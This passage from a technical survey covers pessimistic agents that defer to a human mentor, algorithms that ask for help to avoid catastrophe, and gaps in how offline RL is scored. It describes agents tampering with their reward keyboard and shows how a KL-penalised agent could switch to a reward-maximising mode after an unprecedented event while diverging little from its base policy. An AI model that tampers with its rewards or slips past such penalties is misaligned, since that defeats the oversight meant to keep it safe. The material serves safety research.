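| 0.95 | harmless edge, deadly edge | 0.8 | 0 | long route |
| 0.99 | all three | 0 | 0 | ask the mentor |

If the mentor takes the long route and earns 0.8, this rules out the third world, and the robot can then drive the long route by itself even with β = 0.99.

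The quantity in step 2 is a worst-case expected return, as in a robust MDP, but this agent's uncertainty set contains complete worlds. The agent avoids disasters because the worst case is taken over a set that includes worlds that become fatal after an event that has never happened.

### A twin for every disaster

Let μ be the true world and E any event that an observer could recognize from the history and the agent's latest action. The twin world μ_E is identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list contains the true world and every world-model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. If checking for E takes little enough time and memory, the list also contains the twin. The designers therefore don't need to define the disaster, as long as they have an upper limit on how much computation it would take to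 recognize it.

As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its starting value,

c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).

The models that the agent leaves out in step 1 have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so the agent must keep the twin if the twin's weight is larger than 1 − β. Any policy whose next action would cause E then has a worst case of 0. If another policy has a better worst case, the agent follows it. If every policy has a worst case of 0, the mentor decides.

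The twin could still drop out if the true world itself lost weight through a run of misleading observations. A standard result, Doob's martingale inequality, limits this. The probability that the true world's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Putting the pieces together gives the theorem:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1−β)/(c_E·w(μ)).

The probability covers the agent's whole life, not a single action or run. Cohen and Hutter summarize the result as "pessimists respect precedent".

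Suppose the true world has a prior weight w(μ) of 0.01, c_E is 0.001, and the designers tolerate a 1% chance of failure. With 99% probability, the true world's weight never falls to 0.0001, so the twin's weight stays above 0.001 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁷. The agent therefore needs 1 − β = 10⁻⁷, so it must keep models that cover 99.99999% of its posterior. With 1 − β = 10⁻⁵, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

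The same calculation covers every event whose c_E is at least 0.001 simultaneously. The proof can fail only if the true world loses too much weight, and whether that happens does not depend on which of these events is considered. This is a big advantage over a list of penalties, which needs a separate entry for each disaster.

### Complex disasters and constant questions

Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ) by letting the mentor act for a while and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. In the example, this could relax the requirement on 1 − β from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ at best. It doesn't change c_E, since the data are equally likely under both twins.

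The more complicated E is, the smaller c_E is. In a common type of prior, each extra bit in a model's shortest description halves its weight, so a c_E of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 extra bits. With 40 extra bits, the size of five characters of ordinary text, 1 − β has to be about 10⁻¹⁶. In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen gives "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event to avoid. Defining that event in terms of raw camera images would take far more than 40 bits. It might take fewer if the world-model already represents people, but nobody has calculated c_E for a realistic disaster.

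A β this close to 1 also makes the agent ask for help very often. Suppose that, for every trip number n, the robot considers a world where all reward stops at trip n, with a weight of 0.001/n² relative to the true world. Even if it considers no other false worlds, it must ask the mentor for help on roughly the first 10,000 trips when 1 − β = 10⁻⁷, and on roughly the first 10 trillion when 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁶.

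Cohen acknowledges in the post that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares the idea to limiting an agent's impact, which raises the same doubt about whether one rule can exclude all catastrophes and still leave the agent useful.

The calculation is also computationally infeasible. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm goes through every possible future up to the point where discounting makes later rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that point is 459 steps away. Even with two actions, two observations and three possible rewards, there are more than 10⁴⁹⁵ such futures.

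### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually has an expected return at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor approaches zero. Every action the mentor takes is evidence about which actions are harmless, so more actions become available to the agent.

These results describe the agent's behavior only in the limit, so they don't establish how many questions it asks or how long it performs worse than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, while Plaut and colleagues bound the number of questions in more restricted environments.

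The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent could outperform a human mentor. They say that people often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit them.

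Another informal argument concerns agents that tamper with their own rewards. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and in another it depends on which keys are pressed. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to test the second model. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges the takeover by the first, which predicts low reward because the operator would be very dissatisfied. Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough for this than for the theorem, because both of these models have evidence in their favour, whereas the theorem relies on improbable twin models.

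### Familiar risks and inherited dangers

The theorem applies to the first occurrence of an event. If rewards continue after one fall down the stairwell, the data rule out the world in which a fall ends all reward. Narrower events, such as a fall that injures someone, may still be unprecedented, but the worlds in which they end all reward usually have less weight.

Familiar actions with rare bad outcomes are a more serious gap. Suppose the mentor has often driven both routes, all the kept models give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall on each edge trip, and one of them predicts no further reward after a fall. With γ = 0.99 per trip, the value under that model is about 0.818 for the edge and 0.8 for the long route. The agent therefore takes the edge, as the pessimistic learner did on the dry floor. The theorem doesn't prevent this because driving along the edge has a precedent, and whether the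 robot falls is a matter of chance.

The theorem also rules out only first occurrences that the agent causes. An agent could bring a robot to the point of falling, find that every action has a worst case of 0, and hand the controls to a mentor who can no longer prevent the fall. Cohen answers that "taking an action that will probably lead to a fall" is also an event, and the theorem applies to it if it is simple enough. But recognizing this event may take much more computation than recognizing the fall itself.

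The coin example shows how this can happen. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is biased towards heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but under the agent's policy E is certain to happen. If the agent defers just before E, the mentor's fair flip can cause it. Trusting a mentor therefore means trusting what the mentor would do in situations the agent has created.

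Still, the design requires less of the mentor than many schemes for human supervision do. The mentor only has to be available whenever the agent requests help and be someone who would not carry out a dangerous plan. The mentor doesn't have to spot such a plan and stop it, which may be impossible if the plan is complicated.

### When the twin works against safety

Twins can also defeat a safeguard that developers often use when training language models, a penalty for departing from a base policy that imitates people. The penalty is a KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy, measured in nats. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian average over many models of a trusted person.

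For any event E that has never happened, one of those models behaves exactly like the person until E, and from then on pursues maximum reward by any means. The data can't rule this model out, so the average gives it some weight. If that weight is one in 1,000, an agent can switch to that model's behaviour after E and diverge from the average by at most about 6.9 nats in total, however long it continues. More training data helps little, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so opportunities to switch with little divergence keep arising.

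The paper's experiment shows a mild version of the effect. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Cohen and colleagues allowed it a total divergence of 20 nats from the base model per conversation. The agent used much of this at the start to switch to saying nothing, because the student's empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts better in about 89% of comparisons. Silence isn't a disaster, and Cohen and colleagues consider the systems too weak to show the predicted failure in full. But the experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show while diverging little from the base model.

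*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models of the person gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model puts left and right at 70% and 30% and another at 60% and 40%, the imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and asks for help 10% of the time. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take.

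The threshold α for including models must be less than the tolerated failure probability times the true model's prior weight. This product is 10⁻⁴ for a tolerance of 1% and a weight of 0.01. The bound has no factor c_E because the true model of the person rules out the action without a twin. But the agent can't do anything the person would never do, even if it is harmless.

### Towards versions that can run

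The agent of Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) uses an ordinary average instead of the worst case, and considers rewards as low as −L possible. If a world in which all future rewards are −L has weight q, the average is at most (1−q) − qL. The agent hands over to a mentor when its estimate is −1 or lower, so with L = 1,000, a weight of 0.2% is enough to make it hand over. In effect, the possibility of −L acts as a large penalty for unknown disasters.

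The agent is guaranteed never to cause E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant that nobody has calculated. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is. But each extra bit in K(E) doubles both the necessary L and the bound on the expected number of safety deferrals. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 0.01 for the true world, the bound on deferrals is about 460,000.

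Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. To achieve this, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often but for longer and longer. If γ = 0.99, this schedule gives mentors about 70% of the steps around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion. The agent isn't computable, it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks its safeguards.

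A post titled *safety cases for pessimism* proposes a pessimistic agent that developers could train, but reports no experiments. An adversary learns a world-model that must fit past data nearly as well as the best model, but otherwise predicts as little reward as possible. The agent then trains in that world-model. To keep the agent from refusing to act at all, developers could make it pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie.

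Existing methods use parts of this idea. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low estimates for whatever a language model's current policy produces, while training the policy to raise those estimates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when choosing the best of several responses. Both reduce overestimated rewards, but neither guarantees that the model won't cause an unprecedented event. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) is closer to asking a mentor, because its agent switches to a policy already known to be safe when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, would exceed a budget. This requires a cost function, which Cohen and Hutter wanted to do without.

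One shortcut is to train several neural networks and use the most pessimistic of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Like the four networks in MOReL, they may all predict no fall, in which case none of them serves as the twin.

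## Learning when the payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues present an algorithm and prove bounds on how many questions it asks and on its risk of catastrophe. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it doesn't use a Bayesian model of the world. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

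### Multiplying the payoffs

Their setting is online learning, where an agent makes one decision per round and has to do well while it is still learning. In round t, the agent sees an input x_t, such as a robot's position and speed, and either picks an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product

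μ₁(x₁,y₁) · μ₂(x₂,y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T,y_T),

which equals the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The risks in different rounds don't have to be independent.

The agent never observes these payoffs. A robot that passes the stairwell safely learns that it didn't fall, but not how likely a fall was. The agent learns only from the mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows it what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Like suboptimality in offline RL, regret compares two levels of performance, but it includes everything that happens during learning.

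### Why a low average loss is not enough

The usual goal in online learning is sublinear regret, where the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the average loss per round tends to zero. A typical guarantee limits the total loss to about √T over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is 100, or 0.01 per round, which is good by the usual standard. But if the losses are probabilities of catastrophe, a total loss of 100 means about 100 expected catastrophes. Over a million rounds, the average loss drops to 0.001, but the expected number of catastrophes rises to 1,000. Even a risk of 0.0001 per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

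Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret falls towards zero as the horizon T grows. Although risk adds up over time, this is possible because the agent knows T, the length of the whole job, at the start and can take smaller risks from the first round if the job is longer. To keep the total risk at 1%, it can accept an average risk of one in a million per round if the job lasts 10,000 rounds, and one in 100 million if it lasts a million rounds.

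### Too few questions

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The proof divides this range into many short sections, and in each one a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action's risk is zero at both ends of the section and rises to a small peak in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

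Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent is wrong in about half of them. If the risk rises by 1 per unit of distance, the wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. But the agent takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is roughly one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

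### Few mistakes, each with a small risk

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One such class contains rules of the form "brake if a person is closer than d", where the distance d differs between rules. A common measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no rule brakes for the farther of two people but not the nearer.

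A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. If an adversary picks the inputs, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that reflects how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make.

The other assumption, local generalization, limits how much worse it can be to copy what the mentor did in a similar situation. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, it requires that

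| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If L is 1 per metre, copying the mentor's action from a position one centimetre away adds at most one percentage point of risk.

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a policy from a list of candidates, with more weight on those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
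3. Otherwise, it looks up the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the action that the drawn policy recommends. If that situation is within a distance r, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, and they keep the number of mistakes low. They would not be safe on their own, because a single mistake could be fatal. The third step limits the added risk of each mistake to L·r. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L·r, and this product tends to zero with the right choice of r.

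For n-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question therefore tend to zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm for one-dimensional inputs, with explicit constants. It divides the input range into short intervals. The agent asks one question in each interval and copies the answer there. The algorithm splits an interval in two after the agent has used it many times. For the braking rules, with distances scaled to between 0 and 1 and L = 1, the agent needs at most 100,000 questions to keep the added risk over a million rounds to 1%. For 100 million rounds, a million questions are enough, so the share of rounds with a question drops from 10% to 1%.

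Local generalization is essential. Suppose any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, and the mentor takes one of two actions in a single short interval and the other everywhere else. An agent that asks few questions probably won't find the interval before it makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that its chance of catastrophe again approaches 100%, even though the class of such policies is very simple.

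### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In this model, a warehouse robot could get a perfect score by never leaving its charger. Plaut and colleagues therefore add ordinary reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They consider MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent and nothing resets the agent, and compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state.

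In the "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can only experiment has to guess which is which, so it needs help.

The proof has three steps. The first converts any standard algorithm that receives the correct action in every round into one that receives it only in randomly chosen rounds. The second adds the rule of asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations, which makes the total added risk of catastrophe subconstant. The third shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward is at most (T+1)·R below the mentor's if this added risk is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

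To prove the third step, Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into two parts. The agent may take worse actions than the mentor would in the states it visits, which lowers its total reward by at most R. It may also end up in worse states than the mentor would, which lowers its reward by at most R per step, or T·R in total. If R tends to zero, so does the average loss per step.

A bound on lost reward alone would not rule out late disasters, because a fall in the last few steps of a long job reduces the total reward very little. But the same algorithm also has the subconstant bound on catastrophe.

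Two earlier papers, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy (both 2019), also put bounds on the reward lost by agents that can get help in such environments. According to Plaut and colleagues, both papers assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent comes close to matching its mentor.

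### How many questions in practice

In the 2025 version, the bounds on the added risk of catastrophe, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question, and the average loss of reward all shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives the value of this expression, leaving out the constants and logarithms in the actual bounds.

| Dimensions of the state | One million rounds | One trillion rounds |
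|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Even on a flat floor, a robot's position and velocity take four dimensions, and a camera image takes thousands. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

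Computation is another obstacle. The list of candidate policies in the first paper's proof can have about 10⁵⁶ entries for a class with a VC dimension of 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds.

### Measuring similarity

The distance between two situations has to reflect their difference in risk. At the top of a stairwell, one centimetre may separate a safe turn from a certain fall, in which case L is about 100 per metre. The bound on regret is proportional to L, so it is 100 times weaker than when L = 1.

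Plaut and colleagues reply that distance doesn't have to be physical. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, a good measure would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The algorithm needs accurate distances from such a measure, but it doesn't need to know L or how to construct the measure. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector misses a difference that matters, the agent may act on a misleading precedent without asking for help.

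### Mentors who are unsafe, slow or absent

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The proofs also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, which a tired human supervisor may not do.

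The agent also receives its answer before it has to act. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that people may respond too slowly, and suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to do so safely.

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, for a reward of 0. Otherwise it follows a previously trained policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward in familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can find out whether the policy works only by risking a huge loss.

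The algorithm always abstains when a situation is more than ln T away from the most familiar one. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the evidence shows that this is harmful. When T is a million rounds, the limit is about 13.8, so a single mistake can cause a loss of roughly 14L.

Regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is a weaker guarantee than subconstant regret. Liaw and Plaut point out that a long enough job can make up for any loss in their model, so no error is irreparable for every horizon. The model therefore fits serious but recoverable mistakes better than a fall that destroys the robot.

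### Small experiments

The experiments so far are small, and they test the idea of asking or stopping rather than the algorithms in the proofs. Plaut describes one in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better at deciding when to ask than asking at random.

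In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. This worked because an agent that missed the coin kept playing and so had more chances to ask. The method's success therefore depends on missing the coin being harmless, and Plaut suggests a version of the game in which pursuing the wrong goal kills the agent.

In another experiment, 12 language models used software tools in 144 simulated tasks. Instructions to quit in risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A language model assigned the scores, and the experiment didn't compare these instructions with a safety instruction that didn't mention quitting. An average score over 144 tasks also gives little information about disasters that happen once in 10,000 rounds.

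## How offline RL is scored, and what the scores leave out

Offline RL researchers judge their methods mostly by averages. They train a policy on a public dataset, run it in a simulator and publish its mean return or success rate. These numbers are useful for ranking algorithms, but a policy that occasionally destroys a robot can still get an excellent score.

### From episodes to a single number

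The best-known benchmark is D4RL, the source of the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah datasets in the experiments with wrong rewards. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, pair each dataset, typically a million steps long, with a simulator for testing the trained policy. They put all returns on a common scale:

normalized score = 100 · (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

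The random score is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks its actions at random. The expert score comes from a well-trained online learner for the running robots and from a hand-designed controller for some mazes. For other tasks, Fu and colleagues estimate the highest possible score. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the random and expert scores for halfcheetah are −280 and 12,135, so a return of 6,000 gives a normalized score of about 51.

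Researchers then average over test episodes to score one trained policy, over several training runs with different random seeds to score the algorithm on one task, and often over tasks to get a single figure. The ± in a results table is usually the standard deviation between training runs, not between episodes. For example, *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) gives MOPO a score of 46.6 ± 51.1 on hopper-medium over five runs. With a spread that wide, some of the five policies must have scored around 100 and others close to zero.

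A robot can score highly and still fall in every episode. A hopper collects reward until it falls or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, so one that keeps an expert's pace but always falls at step 950 would score about 95. A learner may also score well without using its rewards, so *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes testing each method with wrong rewards too.

A score of 100 also means different things in different studies. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines the expert as whatever policy generated the dataset, so a learner trained on a poor policy's data can score 100 just by matching that policy.

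### What recent papers publish

According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), methods had saturated the standard D4RL tasks by 2024. Many papers now use OGBench, a harder collection of mazes and robot-arm tasks, and report how often the policy reaches its goal. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) explains that in the version for ordinary offline RL, the agent loses one point per unfinished subtask at each step, and the episode ends when it succeeds. An episode counts as a failure on this benchmark if the agent doesn't reach the goal, whether the robot ran out of time or did something that would have broken its arm.

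Eight papers from 2026 give an idea of current practice. Five report success rates: *OVOGO*, *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, *Three Steps at a Time* and *Dual Advantage Fields*. Two report mean normalized returns, with success or win rates on some tasks: *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*. The evaluation protocols in these seven papers don't include a figure for the worst episodes or a separate count of harmful failures.

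The eighth, *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), does report catastrophe rates and lower-tail figures. But it uses a learned value estimate to define a catastrophe, so the rates are predictions, not counts of observed accidents. The results also depend on how the policy chooses actions during testing. A policy that copied the data had perfect tail figures when it always took its most likely action, but the paper attributes most of this to testing it that way. When the policy instead sampled actions according to their probabilities, it closely matched the policy that the researchers had started from.

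One paper in eight reports anything about catastrophes or the tail of the return distribution. The proportion would be higher among papers on risk or constraints. For instance, Rigter and colleagues published averages for the worst 10% of runs, and DSRL reports an average cost alongside the reward.

### A policy that destroys one robot in 100 episodes

Suppose policy A scores 90 in every episode. Policy B scores 100 in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% it destroys the robot and scores 0. B's mean score is 99, so it ranks above A. In a test of 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that B never fails and averages 100.

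The usual ± would not reveal the problem. If researchers train B's algorithm several times, get the same behaviour each time and test each policy for 100 episodes, they will typically report about 99 ± 1. They would report the same result for an algorithm whose policies never fail but differ by about a point on average.

The simulator also provides a new robot after every failure. An owner with only one robot earns nothing more once B has destroyed it. Over 20 episodes, B's expected total is still higher than A's, at 1,803 points against 1,800, but from 21 episodes on A is ahead. Over 1,000 episodes, A is expected to earn 90,000 points and B about 9,900.

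### Why the interquartile mean drops the worst runs

The most influential reform of RL statistics addressed a different problem, that an apparent improvement may be luck. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most papers compare algorithms using only three to ten training runs per task. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that published medians based on a few runs could be far too high or too low.

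*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average score after pooling all runs on all tasks and discarding the lowest and highest quarters. The ordinary mean can depend on one or two games. Two of the algorithms examined in the paper scored more than 50 times the human level on the game *James Bond*, which pulled up their averages over all games. The median can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks. The IQM avoids both problems, and researchers need far fewer runs to detect a given improvement with it than with the median.

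The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. That makes sense for deciding whether one algorithm tends to beat another, because an unusually good or bad run is mostly noise, but not for certifying a policy. With five runs on each of four tasks, the IQM leaves out the lowest five of the 20 scores. Those five policies could destroy the robot in every episode, and the IQM would be the same as if they had matched the sixth-lowest score.

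Averaging within each run hides rarer failures before any trimming. Each run's score in the Atari study is an average over 100 episodes, so a run that scores 100 in 99 episodes and 0 in one disastrous episode still averages 99 and stays among the better runs.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM together with performance profiles, which show what fraction of runs exceeds each possible score, and the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target. Unlike the IQM, these two measures don't discard the bad runs. They add that a profile of single episodes, instead of runs, could help measure an algorithm's reliability.

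### Measures of reliability

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures both the spread of results and the risk of very bad ones. It does this over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a fixed policy. The risk measure is CVaR, which shows how bad an unlucky run is when applied to training runs, and how bad an unlucky episode is when applied to episodes of a fixed policy.

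They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robots and tested every finished policy in 30 runs of 1,000 steps each. SAC and TD3, two popular online algorithms, had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on all the reliability measures for finished policies. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the same measures to agents that defend computer networks.

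The choice of measure decides which of the two policies in the example looks better.

| Measure, applied to single episodes | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 99 | B |
| Median | 90 | 100 | B |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 100 | B |
| Optimality gap, target 100 | 10 | 1 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 90 | 90 | neither |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 90 | 80 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 90 | 0 | A |
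| Episodes that destroy the robot | 0% | 1% | A |

These are the true values, but with 30 test episodes there is a 74% chance that B never fails, in which case its estimated CVaR is 100 at every level. Chan and colleagues also convert their results to rankings when they compare algorithms across tasks, and rankings don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

Some researchers instead publish the result of the worst training run. This helps reveal whether an algorithm sometimes produces a useless policy, as MOPO apparently did on hopper-medium. It does little to reveal B's failures, because even a run with three destroyed robots in 100 episodes scores 97. Counting failures per run or per episode is the most direct measure, but researchers have to define a failure and record each one.

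### Tuning by trial and error

Published scores also depend on trials that a hospital or a warehouse could not run. Offline RL algorithms have many settings, such as the strength of the pessimism penalty, and researchers commonly train policies with different settings, test them all in the simulator and report the best. Fu and colleagues warned in 2020 that this leads to overly optimistic expectations for systems that have to learn offline. They set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final test. According to Jackson and colleagues, many researchers still tune with online trials, often without reporting how many they used.

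Tuning can have a large effect on scores. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) retested an earlier method, ReBRAC, with a larger discount factor and other settings chosen for the task, and its success rate on one group of mazes rose from 81% to 95.9%. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets and found that careful tuning often changed the ranking of algorithms. Picking the best of many noisy test results also overestimates true performance, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

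*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) examines how algorithms compare when the user can test only a few policies. On one hopper dataset, a user who tests a single randomly chosen setting gets an average return of 1,794 by copying the data and 1,773 with CQL. The best of 30 CQL settings returns 2,832, while the best of the only three settings available for copying returns 2,179. CQL is clearly ahead if only the best results are reported, but a user who could test no more than four policies would do better by copying.

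Jackson and colleagues count the trials more strictly, in episodes. They train 20 policies with different settings, record the returns of many episodes from each, and simulate a user choosing among eight of them. The user runs one episode at a time, using a rule that favours policies with a high average return or few trials so far. After each episode, the researchers record the true mean return of the policy that currently looks best. ReBRAC came first at some number of trials on five of nine datasets, and IQL on four. MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method, COMBO, never ranked higher than sixth of ten on tasks other than running.

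More testing sometimes made the choice of policy worse at first. Some of the ReBRAC policies for hopper-medium, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a lower mean return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose a third policy, C, scores 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest, for a mean of 85. A user who tries C and the steady policy A once each will prefer C 85% of the time.

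This makes the reporting of tuning more honest, but it counts every episode equally, regardless of the damage done. The user's rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas a lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty, and it tries every candidate at least once. Running 100 episodes with policies like B would destroy one robot on average. The final comparison also still uses mean returns.

Some researchers try to tune without any trials. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies holding buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. Its first experiments used simulated trials to choose the settings. A later one used only historical data, an approach the paper describes as safer.

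### Estimating a policy's performance from the log

Choosing a policy without trials requires off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records of another policy's decisions. One method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight equal to

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the behaviour policy).

The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that these weights become extreme when the two policies differ a lot, which makes the estimates vary widely. Capping the weights reduces this variation but biases the estimates.

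Rare outcomes make this much worse. Suppose the warehouse log has 10,000 trips, the drivers took the edge route on 1% of them, and one edge trip in 1,000 ends in a fall. The new policy always takes the edge, so each of the 100 recorded edge trips gets a weight of 100. The chance that none of them ended in a fall is 90%, and in that case the estimated fall rate is zero. If one did, the estimate is 100/10,000, or 1%, which is ten times too high. No log with 100 edge trips can give an estimate close to the true 0.1%. Capping the weights at 10 would make the estimate ten times too low on average.

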